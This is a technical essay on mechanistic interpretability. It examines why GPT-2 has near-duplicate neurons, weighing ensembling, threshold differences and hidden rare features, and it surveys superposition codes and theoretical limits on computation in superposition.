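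The variance formula also applies only to neurons that push in the same direction. Suppose a prediction neuron adds $2f + e_1$ to the logits of years, and a suppression neuron subtracts $f + e_2$. The total is $f + e_1 - e_2$, and its error has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With independent errors, this is twice the variance of a single neuron's error. The pair is more accurate than one neuron only if $\rho$ is above 0.5, so that enough of the error is shared and cancels. Independent errors could explain why a model has several prediction neurons for years, or several suppression neurons, but not why it has both kinds. A suppression neuron in a later layer makes more sense as a correction, since its input already includes what the prediction neurons added.

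### A pair with opposite output weights

Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that neurons with opposite output weights might form ensembles. Their example is the pair with a cosine of −0.886, which makes the model's predictions more or less certain but barely affects which token the model favours.

They act through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the unembedding. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that $W_U$ maps to zero, the standard deviation rises and all the logits shrink. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the model favours the first by 88% to 12%. Doubling the standard deviation halves the logits to 2 and 1, and the split becomes 73% to 27%. A neuron with the opposite output vector can cancel part of what is already there, which lowers the standard deviation and makes the prediction more confident.

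Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They fixed single neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small at their average activation over 25,600 tokens of text, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, the kind that change the model's confidence, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The output weights of all six lie almost entirely within about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and those dimensions have hardly any direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

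Six neurons in one layer that all adjust confidence could be an ensemble, but the experiment fixed one neuron at a time, so it does not show whether their errors are independent. The opposite pair has a simpler explanation. A GELU neuron can add its output vector in large amounts but can hardly subtract it, so a model that needs to move in both directions along a line needs two neurons. Each supplies half of the range, and neither is a noisy version of the other. If the two neurons have opposite input weights, opposite output weights and no biases, their sum is exactly linear, since $\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z$.

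### The "prediction ensembling" stage

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of an ensemble to whole layers. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and the middle layers were the least sensitive. They propose that a model processes text in four overlapping stages: combining tokens into words and phrases, building features, converting these into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. They call the third stage "prediction ensembling" because many neurons contribute to the same prediction.

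Across 16 models from five families, prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Lad and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These intermediate predictions approached the final one fastest where prediction neurons became more common. This correlation across layers would also appear if each prediction neuron dealt with a different set of tokens.

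They came closer to testing ensembles directly in an experiment on the ending "-ing". The task was to predict from 24 tokens of context whether the last token ended in "-ing", which it did in half the cases. They recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL one position before the last token, then trained linear classifiers on either one neuron or the best $k$ neurons together. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and they were about as accurate as the model's own top prediction. Groups were more accurate than single neurons and sometimes more accurate than the model.

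The comparison with the model is less impressive than it sounds, because the model must predict one token from its whole vocabulary, while the classifier makes only a yes-or-no prediction. If the model gives "-ing" words a total probability of 45%, spread over many verbs, its top prediction may still be "the".

The comparison with single neurons matters more, but it doesn't distinguish repeated estimates from complementary ones. A group would also outperform a single neuron if one neuron responded to contexts such as "is" and another to contexts such as "by", with almost no overlap. The classifier can also give each neuron whatever weight works best, whereas the model's output weights are fixed.

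The size of the improvement could still indicate the correlation $\rho$ between the neurons' errors. If single neurons are right 70% of the time and their errors are normally distributed, the variance formula predicts that an equal average of four will be right 85% of the time if the errors are independent, and 75% if their correlation is 0.5. Running the test with equal weights on neurons active in the same contexts would give an estimate of $\rho$.

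Other findings about late layers suggest that $\rho$ may be fairly high. Gerstner and Schütze found individual late-layer neurons in gated models whose output had the same meaning as the input they detect. These neurons seem to reinforce a prediction that is already in the residual stream. If that prediction is wrong, such a neuron reinforces the mistake, so its error is not independent of earlier neurons' errors.

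Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so one neuron in that block could contribute several estimates of the same feature, each from an updated residual stream, without being duplicated. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the looped models it examined have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once. In a model called Ouro, however, such neurons also occur in the repeated block.

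### Groups with independent noise in image models

The most direct measurements of independent errors inside a network come from image classifiers. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied the last hidden layer of wide networks in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021). They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. They repeated this with 500 subsets of each size, on handwritten digits and on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

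Above a minimum subset size, the error approached that of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, and the remaining gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. The standard error of an average of independent measurements falls at the same rate. The minimum subset size was about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR10 and 200 for CIFAR100, in layers of 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons respectively.

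Doimo and colleagues then used a linear map to predict the activations of the whole layer from those of a subset, and measured the errors. Above the minimum size, the map explained nearly all the variance, and its errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. Below it, the errors were large and correlated, because the subset lacked some features altogether. They call a subset above the minimum size a "clone". A layer of 512 neurons has room for about ten clones on the digits and five on CIFAR10.

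Training appears to produce these clones only under some conditions. Without weight decay, the errors stayed correlated throughout training, even in a very wide network. Clones also appeared only in networks that classified every training image correctly. Networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, showed no sign of clones. Their training error was still about 8% with 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer.

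Like the ImageNet networks, GPT-2 can't reach zero training error, partly because the next word is often a matter of chance, and it probably has more features than neurons. If the same conditions hold for language models, GPT-2 as a whole should not divide into clones. But individual features, particularly common ones such as years, could still have several estimators. The role of weight decay also suggests that this penalty could encourage redundancy without producing exact copies.

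A clone is also very different from a duplicated neuron, because it consists of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and no two neurons in the layer need to be alike. If each neuron in a layer is a random mixture of the same 12 independent quantities plus some noise, almost any 100 neurons are enough to recover all 12, although most pairs of neurons have low correlations. The results of Doimo and colleagues show that training can produce redundancy with independent errors, but not that it produces pairs of neurons that are active on the same inputs.

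### Different thresholds instead of different errors

Neurons that respond to the same feature may also be parts of one computation. Suppose $f$ is the strength of the evidence that the next token is a year. One ReLU neuron has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(f)$ and raises the logits of years, while another has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-1)$ and lowers them by the same amount per unit. For positive $f$, their sum is

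$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f) - \mathrm{ReLU}(f-1) = \min(f, 1).$$

The total rises with the evidence up to 1 and then stays there, which a single ReLU neuron can't do. If $f$ varies evenly between 0 and 3, the two activations have a correlation of 0.96, so the neurons look like duplicates. The example involves no noise or averaging. With more neurons at other thresholds, the total can follow almost any continuous function of $f$.

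This would explain the observations about years as well as ensembling does. The second neuron is a suppression neuron that needs stronger evidence, so it is active mostly when the next token is a year. If the first neuron alone would push the probability too high on strong evidence, the pair is also better calibrated.

In the simplest version of this reading, the neurons differ only in their thresholds, so their input weights would have a cosine near 1. GPT-2 has very few such pairs, which counts against this version. The neurons would also have to differ in direction, each responding to the shared feature and to some others. Neurons in different layers could also fit the reading, since the direction that represents a feature may change between layers.

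The closest example in a trained language model is in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which examines how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Each of the layer 10 neurons examined raises the scores of some end years and lowers the scores of others, depending on the start year. None of these neurons alone favours all the later years over all the earlier ones, but the combined output of the ten most important roughly does, and adding more neurons sharpens the boundary between earlier and later years.

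These neurons are better described as each doing part of the computation than as noisy estimates of "later than the start year". Judged as an estimate, each neuron would have a large error, and the errors would partly cancel in the sum. But the errors depend on the start year in a regular way, and the other neurons compensate for them at particular years. The paper's analysis covers what the neurons contribute to the output, so it doesn't establish that they share an input direction and differ in their thresholds. The ten position neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are similar, because their shifted patterns cover different ranges of one quantity.

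### Measurements that would separate the two readings

One could distinguish noisy estimates from parts of a computation by plotting each neuron's average activation against the strength of the feature. Write $g_i(f)$ for this average and split the activation into

$$a_i = g_i(f) + e_i .$$

If the neurons form an ensemble, their curves $g_i$ should have the same shape up to scale, and the errors $e_i$ should be sizeable and only weakly correlated. If the neurons have different thresholds, the curves should bend at different values of $f$, and the errors can be close to zero. Both could be true of one group, and the split between curves and errors would then show how much each explanation contributes.

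The result depends on how one measures $f$. If $f$ is whether the next token is a year, all the neurons share a large error, because "she moved there in" may continue with "1990" or "March" and no neuron has access to the next token. The measured $\rho$ would then be high even for a useful ensemble. If one takes $f$ from the model's own residual stream, any error already in the stream becomes part of $f$, and $\rho$ comes out too low. The probability of a year according to a much stronger language model would be a better choice, since it leaves out most of the unavoidable uncertainty and doesn't depend on GPT-2's mistakes.

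One could then check the result in the model by replacing the activation of every neuron in the group with that of a single member, rescaled to match the mean and variance of the neuron it replaces. In an ensemble, the average response to $f$ would stay the same and only the noise variance would increase, from $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/k)$ to $\sigma^2$, so the loss would rise a little at all strengths of the feature. For neurons with different thresholds, the replacement would change the shape of the combined curve, so the loss should rise mainly at the strengths where the original curves bend differently, and the model's predictions there should be wrong in a consistent direction.

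## The same common feature, different rare ones

Two neurons can respond to the same common feature and still serve different functions if each also responds to rare features that the other does not. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among their possible explanations but did not test it. If it is right, the duplicates are less wasteful than they look, because a merged neuron could no longer distinguish the rare features. The explanation works only if neurons with different rare features can respond almost identically to ordinary text.

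### Why correlation misses rare features

Suppose neurons G and H share a feature that is present on 1% of tokens. Each neuron also responds to one private feature, which is present on 0.001% of tokens and doesn't affect the other neuron. For simplicity, assume that each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, and that the features' directions in the residual stream are perpendicular. Assume also that each neuron responds linearly and equally strongly to both of its features.

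Let $c$ be the common feature and $g$ and $h$ the private ones, each equal to 0 or 1. The activations are then

$$a_G = c + g, \qquad a_H = c + h .$$

The input weights of each neuron are the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one of which the neurons share, so their cosine is 0.5. A feature that is on with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the common feature and 0.00001 for a private one. Only the common feature contributes to the covariance, so the correlation is

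$$\rho = \frac{0.0099}{0.0099 + 0.00001} \approx 0.999 .$$

If each neuron has $m$ private features of frequency $q$ instead of one, the formulas become

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+m}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + m\,q(1-q)} .$$

| Private features per neuron | Cosine of input weights | Correlation of activations | Share of a neuron's activations due to private features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
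| 10 | 0.09 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| 330 | 0.003 | 0.750 | 25% |

The cosine falls quickly because every feature counts equally in it. The correlation follows the covariance formula given earlier for weights, so each feature counts in proportion to its variance, which for a rare feature is almost the same as its frequency. With 50 private features each, G and H would have a correlation of 0.95, but their cosine would be below about 0.13, the cosine between a random neuron in GPT-2 medium and its best match. Correlation over ordinary text can therefore hardly detect rare features, and a search for similar weights would not pair these two neurons.

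The assumptions about linearity matter little here. If each feature alone raises a GELU neuron's input from −2 to 2, the neuron again has only two usual activations, −0.05 and 1.95. The linearity assumptions fail only when two of the neuron's features occur on the same token, which happens on about five tokens in a million with 50 private features. How strongly the neurons respond to each feature matters more. If G and H responded three times as strongly to their private features as to the common one, each private feature would contribute nine times the variance, and with 50 of them the correlation would drop to 0.69.

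A neuron with private features can also count as universal. If the best random mixture has a correlation of 0.25 with a neuron, the neuron must have a correlation above 0.75 with its match in another model to qualify. Two neurons with almost 330 private features each would still meet that threshold. So a high correlation between neurons in different models is not itself evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

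The information is still in the data. A private feature that occurs on 0.001% of tokens appears about 1,000 times in 100 million tokens. A list of the tokens on which G is strongly active and H is not would include almost all of these occurrences. They disappear only when one reduces the 100 million pairs of activations to a single number.

### Spelling variants of one word

The most direct evidence of such differences in GPT-2 comes from unigram neurons, which respond to one word or piece of a word. A common word often has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because it can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore separated cases where the letters form a whole word, begin a longer word or come later in one. The letters "an" do all three, in "an", "anagram" and "gigantism". In some cases but not all, near-duplicate neurons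 responded differently from each other to these forms, though Gurnee and colleagues did not count how many duplicates differ in this way.

Such a difference could help prediction. After the article "an", the next word usually begins with a vowel, while after the "an" in "gigantism" the model should predict "tism". A neuron that responds to both can't promote either continuation without also promoting it in the wrong place. A neuron that responds only to the article can promote words that begin with a vowel without also promoting them in the middle of "gigantism".

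But some of the differences need a closer look because GPT-2 has no access to later tokens. At the token " an", it has no direct information about whether "agram" follows. If a neuron is more active on whole words than on the first pieces of longer words, the cause must be the preceding text or a difference in tokens, such as a capital letter. Later pieces of a word are easier to distinguish from whole words because they usually lack a preceding space.

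Variants like these would also have little effect on the correlation. If 5% of all occurrences of "an" were pieces of longer words, a neuron that ignored them would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with one that responded equally to every occurrence.

The spelling variants show that near-duplicate neurons can differ on less common inputs, but they are only a mild form of the rare-feature explanation. The forms of one word are related, so each neuron could still be close to monosemantic. Unrelated rare features are harder to find because nobody has specified them in advance, whereas the spelling comparison needed only three categories.

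### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most. In the worked example, this would usually miss the private features. If G has one private feature and responds to it as strongly as to the common one, a set of 100 strong examples has about a 10% chance of including it. With 50 private features, about one example in 20 would come from one of them. These examples would probably each involve a different feature, so a reader might well dismiss them as noise. If G responds slightly less strongly to its private features, the strongest examples will include none of them.

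Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, developed a way to sort a larger number of examples automatically. He multiplied the residual stream vector that a neuron receives by the neuron's input weights, entry by entry:

$$e = x \odot w_{\text{in}} .$$

The entries of $e$ add up to the dot product $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$, so $e$ describes which parts of the input raised or lowered the neuron's activation. Two examples with similar vectors $e$ presumably activated the neuron for similar reasons. Foote grouped examples by the cosine similarity of these vectors.

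Foote applied the method to GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron he kept up to 100 examples whose activation was at least 75% of the neuron's highest recorded activation. He took the first 100 above this level instead of the strongest 100, to include more of the neuron's behaviour below its maximum. One neuron in the seventh layer had six groups of examples, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had one common behaviour and one rare one, with almost 50 examples of the common behaviour for each example of the rare one. With at most 100 examples, that leaves about two for the rare behaviour. Foote notes that a reader would naturally take this neuron to be monosemantic.

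Multiplying the residual stream vectors by the input weights gave Foote tighter and more distinct groups than comparing the vectors alone. The median distance within groups fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But the grouping depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged could still change the groups.

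This study confirms that neurons in GPT-2 small can have rare behaviours that are easy to overlook, but it can't find very rare ones. A behaviour that accounts for 2% of a neuron's strong activations should appear about twice in 100 examples, but the private feature in the worked example accounts for only 0.1%. The study also leaves out responses below 75% of the maximum. Foote connects the problem to an effect that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021, in which a neuron's top examples suggest a simple meaning but its weaker examples reveal many others.

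Testing a description on random text doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain why in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, using an example about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates will then look perfectly accurate, because it correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every token in the sample.

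Zhang and Wang instead give a language model the description and three examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them. Every question then includes an input on which the feature is relatively active. But if only one in a thousand of those inputs involved Los Angeles, hardly any question would include it.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

Analysing a neuron's weights directly avoids the bias towards common inputs, because the weights don't depend on how often each feature occurs. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduced one such method, ROTATE, which takes one of a neuron's weight vectors and looks for nearby directions that stand out on a small set of tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels.

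A candidate direction $v$ gives each token a score through the product $W_U v$, and high kurtosis again means that a few scores stand out. Starting from the weight vector $w$, ROTATE adjusts $v$ to minimise

$$-\lambda \log\!\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v) .$$

The first term favours directions that concentrate on a few tokens, and the last two penalise directions far from the original weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding a channel, the program masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so that the next channel concerns different tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches for each weight vector, and together the channels reproduced its direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

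The method was tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models have gated neurons, and the tests on inputs used the gate weights. A language model described each channel in words and wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. For 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the layer, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Features from sparse autoencoders passed the same test 33% to 49% of the time, and random ones 17% to 25%.

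Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. They took each neuron's 1,000 strongest activations among two million tokens and assigned each activation to the channel $v$ most closely aligned with the residual stream at that token. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the channel. Removing a channel $v$ of length 1 lowers the neuron's input by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$, and the assigned channel is by definition the one with the largest $v\cdot x$. However, this choice does not guarantee that one channel accounts for nearly the whole activation.

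Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions from ROTATE into descriptions of whole neurons and compared them with existing descriptions that another group had produced from the strongest examples. A language model judged which description better explained why the neuron was active on a given text. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the ROTATE descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Their advantage was largest in this range, as one would expect if the strongest examples leave out part of what a neuron does.

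The number of channels doesn't measure how many features a neuron has. Masking forces each search to find something new, even if the neuron has no other function. Between 29% and 54% of the channel descriptions failed the test with matching texts, and some of those channels may only reflect interference. ROTATE also describes everything in terms of tokens, so it may miss a feature such as "this text is in German" if no small set of tokens represents it. This limitation matters less for unigram neurons.

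### Comparing the rare features of two duplicates

The rare-feature explanation predicts that two duplicates share one group of examples or one channel and differ in most of the others. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the rare features of matched duplicates. Foote analysed neurons individually, as did Avrahamy and colleagues, although a website accompanying Foote's paper links each group of examples to similar groups for other neurons. So none of the three papers tests the explanation.

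Both methods could help with such a test. ROTATE also works for ungated neurons. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so one can relate the input weights of its early neurons directly to tokens. For two near-duplicate neurons that respond to a word such as "on", one would compare their lists of channels and check whether tokens from the channels that differ activate only one of the neurons.

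One could also collect the tokens on which only one of the two neurons is strongly active and group them by Foote's method. If the neurons have separate rare features, these tokens should form recognisable groups that also appear in a second body of text. If the neurons differ mainly through scattered interference, there should be few clear groups. Neither result would establish that later layers use the differences. Testing that requires changing the neurons and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

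Zhang and Wang compared pairs of features in sparse autoencoders in this way. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. Many pairs have similar decoder directions but different encoder directions. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, for example, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 for their decoders but only 0.21 for their encoders. In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either decoder direction where neither feature was active raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount. On average, 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoders were active at largely separate positions. As in the rare-feature explanation, features that look redundant by one measure differ in what activates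 them. However, these pairs share an output, whereas GPT-2's duplicates share their most common inputs. Zhang and Wang point out that training an autoencoder penalises activity, so merging two features with the same encoder would lower the penalty. Language-model training usually has no such penalty, which may be one reason functional duplicates can survive in language models.

### Shared neurons in larger models

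If neurons shared between models become more selective as models grow, they have less room for undetected rare features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports this trend alongside its power law for the number of shared neurons. The researchers measured a neuron's selectivity by the kurtosis of the cosines between its output weights and the unembedding vectors of all tokens. In the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the average kurtosis of shared neurons rose with model size, while that of other neurons stayed close to the value for a normal distribution.

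The paper explains both trends with its capacity model, in which a limited budget determines how cleanly single neurons can represent each feature. The cleanness of feature $r$ is the share of variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by everything else that varies there:

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance due to feature } r}{\text{variance due to other features and noise}} .$$

If one tries to estimate the feature from this neuron alone, and all the quantities are normally distributed, a fraction $1/(1+s_r)$ of the feature's variance remains unexplained. The benefit of a cleaner neuron therefore grows as $\log(1+s_r)$, with diminishing returns. The researchers assume that the importance of features falls off as a power of their rank, $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. At the best allocation, an extra unit of cleanness is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which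 gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0 ,$$

and zero for all less important features. The total budget is proportional to the number of neurons $N$, and adding up the $s_r$ shows that the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

For example, with $\beta = 2$ and a budget equal to the number of neurons, a network of 10,000 neurons has its cutoff at rank 101, and 71 features have a cleanness above 1, so each must have its own neuron. With 40,000 neurons, the cutoff is at rank 201, and 142 features have a cleanness above 1. Quadrupling the neurons therefore only doubles the number of dedicated ones, but it raises the tenth feature's cleanness from about 101 to 403. The features beyond the cutoff remain mixed in the other neurons. The model therefore predicts that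 as networks grow, shared neurons become more selective but make up a smaller fraction of the network.

A high value of $s_r$ doesn't rule out rare features, because $s_r$ is a ratio of variances and, like correlation, is barely affected by them. In the worked example with 50 private features per neuron, the common feature contributes a variance of 0.0099 and the private ones a total of 0.0005. Ignoring noise, the cleanness is about 20, well above 1. For two neurons with equal cleanness $s$, the capacity model predicts a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, which is again 0.95. The model would therefore classify G and H as dedicated to the common feature, even though each also responds to 50 others.

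The kurtosis of the output weights is a better test because every token in the vocabulary counts equally. If an output vector in GPT-2 medium points exactly along one token's unembedding vector, and the other tokens' vectors are treated as random, its kurtosis is about 20 above that of a normal distribution. If the output vector is instead an equal mixture of 51 perpendicular token directions, the excess is only about 0.3. A rising average kurtosis therefore makes it less likely that shared neurons typically divide their output equally among dozens of unrelated tokens.

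This test covers only what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not what activates it, and it might miss a rare feature that contributes only a small part of the output weights. It is also less informative for early neurons, which may supply features to later layers without making any particular next token more likely. A few very selective neurons can also raise the average for the whole group.

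The study also looked closely at a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. The researchers ranked a collection of functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation, used the ranking to select functions, and compared the selection with the actual JavaScript functions. The F1 score was 0.98, against 0.09 for an unshared neuron from the same layer that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript. This is strong evidence that the shared neuron distinguishes JavaScript from other code. But averaging over a whole function would hide a private feature that occurs on a few tokens, and the collection contained no ordinary prose.

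The researchers also had a language model judge whether single neurons in image models respond to one coherent visual feature. In larger models, the proportion of neurons that met this test was higher among shared neurons and lower among the others. Each judgement used the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly, so it could have missed rare features for the same reason as in text.

The study's one-to-one matching can't count duplicates within a model. The researchers also tried a looser rule, under which two neurons match if each is among the few neurons closest to the other. This produced more matches with similar exponents. Some of the additional matches could be duplicates, but their number doesn't show whether they are.

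GPT-2 small and medium are among the smallest models in the study, so if this trend holds, their shared neurons should be among the least selective. The rare-feature explanation could therefore still hold for GPT-2 even if shared neurons are more selective in larger models. Greater selectivity would suggest that in larger models, functional duplicates among the shared neurons are either fewer or closer to exact copies.

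### Why both neurons respond to the common feature

Private features explain why G and H are not interchangeable, but not why H responds to the common feature at all. With 50 private features, about 95% of H's activations come from the common feature, so H's activation alone is weak evidence that one of its private features is present. Later layers could resolve this ambiguity by comparing the two neurons, since a private feature of H leaves G inactive, but they wouldn't need to if only G responded to the common feature.

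The rare-feature explanation therefore requires some benefit from having several neurons for the common feature, and averaging out errors could provide one. In the earlier ensembling example, a second neuron with independent errors reduced the loss by 0.025 nats at a position where the model gave a feature a probability of 50%. If 1% of positions are like this, the average reduction is 0.00025 nats per token. Fifty private features that each reduce the loss by 1 nat where they occur would reduce the average by another 0.0005 nats per token. These figures are assumptions, but they show that the two benefits can be of similar size, in which case training would favor neurons that provide both.

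## How one code can combine ensembling and polysemantic neurons

The ensembling and rare-feature explanations are compatible. If each feature activates several neurons and each neuron responds to many features, every feature has several estimators even though no neuron is monosemantic. The simplest code of this kind assigns each feature a random set of neurons.

### A code of random sets

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each feature activates a random 50 of them. If there are 10,000 features, each neuron responds to about 500 of them. For simplicity, let a neuron's activation be the number of its features that are present. A later layer can read a feature by averaging the activations of its 50 neurons. If only that feature is present, the average is 1.

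Now suppose that one other feature is present too. Two random sets of 50 share $50 \times 50 / 1{,}000 = 2.5$ neurons on average, so the other feature adds a mean error of $2.5/50 = 0.05$. Reading only one of the 50 neurons would give the same mean error, because that neuron has a 5% chance of also serving the other feature. The difference is in the spread. A single neuron is off by either 0 or 1, while the average is usually off by a few hundredths:

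$$\mathrm{sd}_1 = \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.22, \qquad \mathrm{sd}_{50} \approx \frac{0.22}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.03 .$$

Each feature that is present raises the mean activation of the whole layer by exactly 0.05, so a later layer can remove the mean error by subtracting that mean. The spread of the error remains, and it grows with the number of features present. With ten other features present, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a threshold halfway between "absent" and "present" almost never misclassifies a feature. With a hundred others, it is about 0.3, and roughly one absent feature in twenty exceeds the threshold, or some 500 of the 10,000. The code therefore works only if few features are present at once.

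Ensembling needs errors that are at least partly independent. In this code, a neuron's errors come from the other features that make it polysemantic, and these mostly differ between neurons. Two neurons that share a feature each respond to about 500 others, but have only about 25 of those in common. If all features are equally frequent and independent, the two neurons' errors have a correlation of about 25/500, or 0.05. By the earlier variance formula, averaging then removes most of the error.

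The idea predates its use in interpretability. Hyperdimensional computing represents symbols as long random vectors, and *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes any subset of a vector's components as representing the same thing as the whole vector, but less precisely. Similarly, reading only 25 of the 50 neurons in the example would raise the standard deviation from 0.03 to about 0.04.

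### What a larger set gains

The comparison with a single neuron makes averaging look better than it is, because a code could instead assign each feature one random neuron. Two features would then collide with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A collision causes an error of 1, so the standard deviation is again about 0.03. Sets of 50 neurons reduce the error from each collision but make collisions far more frequent.

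Linsefors and Bushnaq derived a more general version of this result in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025). They embed many small networks, or circuits, in one large network and copy each circuit neuron into $S$ neurons of the large one. Two circuits share at most one of these neurons for each circuit neuron, and a later layer reads each circuit neuron by averaging its copies. The mean squared interference between two circuits does not depend on $S$, but the largest interference falls as $1/S$, so errors become smaller but more frequent as $S$ grows.

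Whether that is an improvement depends on how the task penalises errors. In the example, the mean squared error is about 0.001 for one neuron per feature and 0.0009 for sets of 50. The mean fourth power of the error is more than 300 times smaller for sets of 50, at about 0.000003 compared with 0.001 for one neuron.

No linear readout could do much better than the random sets by the squared measure. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on the mean squared interference, relative to the signal, when $F$ features share $n$ neurons:

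$$\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)} .$$

For 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the square root of the bound is 0.030. Borobia and colleagues found that codes with random entries come within 0.05% of the bound with the best possible readout. Low interference in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training produced a special arrangement of features.

### How much a layer can compute

So far the neurons have only stored features. In computation in superposition, a layer also computes more functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied an early toy example, the absolute values of sparse inputs, which a ReLU layer can compute exactly with two neurons per input. In *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) chose a task that is easier to analyse, which they call Universal AND. Given $m$ features that are each present or absent,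 the layer must compute for every pair whether both are present. Using one neuron per pair would take $m(m-1)/2$ neurons.

Their construction again uses random sets. Each neuron has an input weight of 1 for a random subset of the features, a weight of 0 for the rest, and a bias of −1. With ReLU, its activation is the number of features in its subset that are present, minus one, or zero if none is present. A later layer detects whether features A and B are both present by averaging the activations of the neurons that have both in their subsets. If only A and B are present, each of these neurons has an activation of 1. If only A and C are present, only those that also have C in their subsets are active.

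For example, suppose each of 1,000 features connects to each of 20,000 neurons with a probability of 5%. Each pair of features then shares about 50 neurons. The layer computes 499,500 pairs, about 25 times as many as it has neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 1,250 of them. If A and C are present, the estimate for "A and B" has a mean error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, as in the storage example.

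Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved theorems based on this construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The theorems require every estimate to be within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the correct 0 or 1, and assume that at most $s$ features are present at a time. If each input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If the inputs are in superposition, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors.

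Errors would grow if such layers followed one another directly, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with error-correction layers, which reduce the interference before the next computation. A network about $m^{2/3}s^2$ neurons wide can then emulate a logical circuit with many layers of $m$ values each, for almost all inputs on which the circuit stays sparse. Ignoring logarithmic factors and $s^2$, $n$ neurons can handle about $n^{1.5}$ features. This would be about 30,000 features for 1,000 neurons, but the ignored factors reduce the number considerably.

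There is also an upper limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations. The number of features a layer can compute therefore grows no faster than the square of its width. Linsefors and Bushnaq arrive at a similar scale. In their construction, a network with $D$ neurons per layer has room for about

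$$\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

circuits of width $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, if no more than $z$ are active at once. Mere storage is much cheaper, since the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

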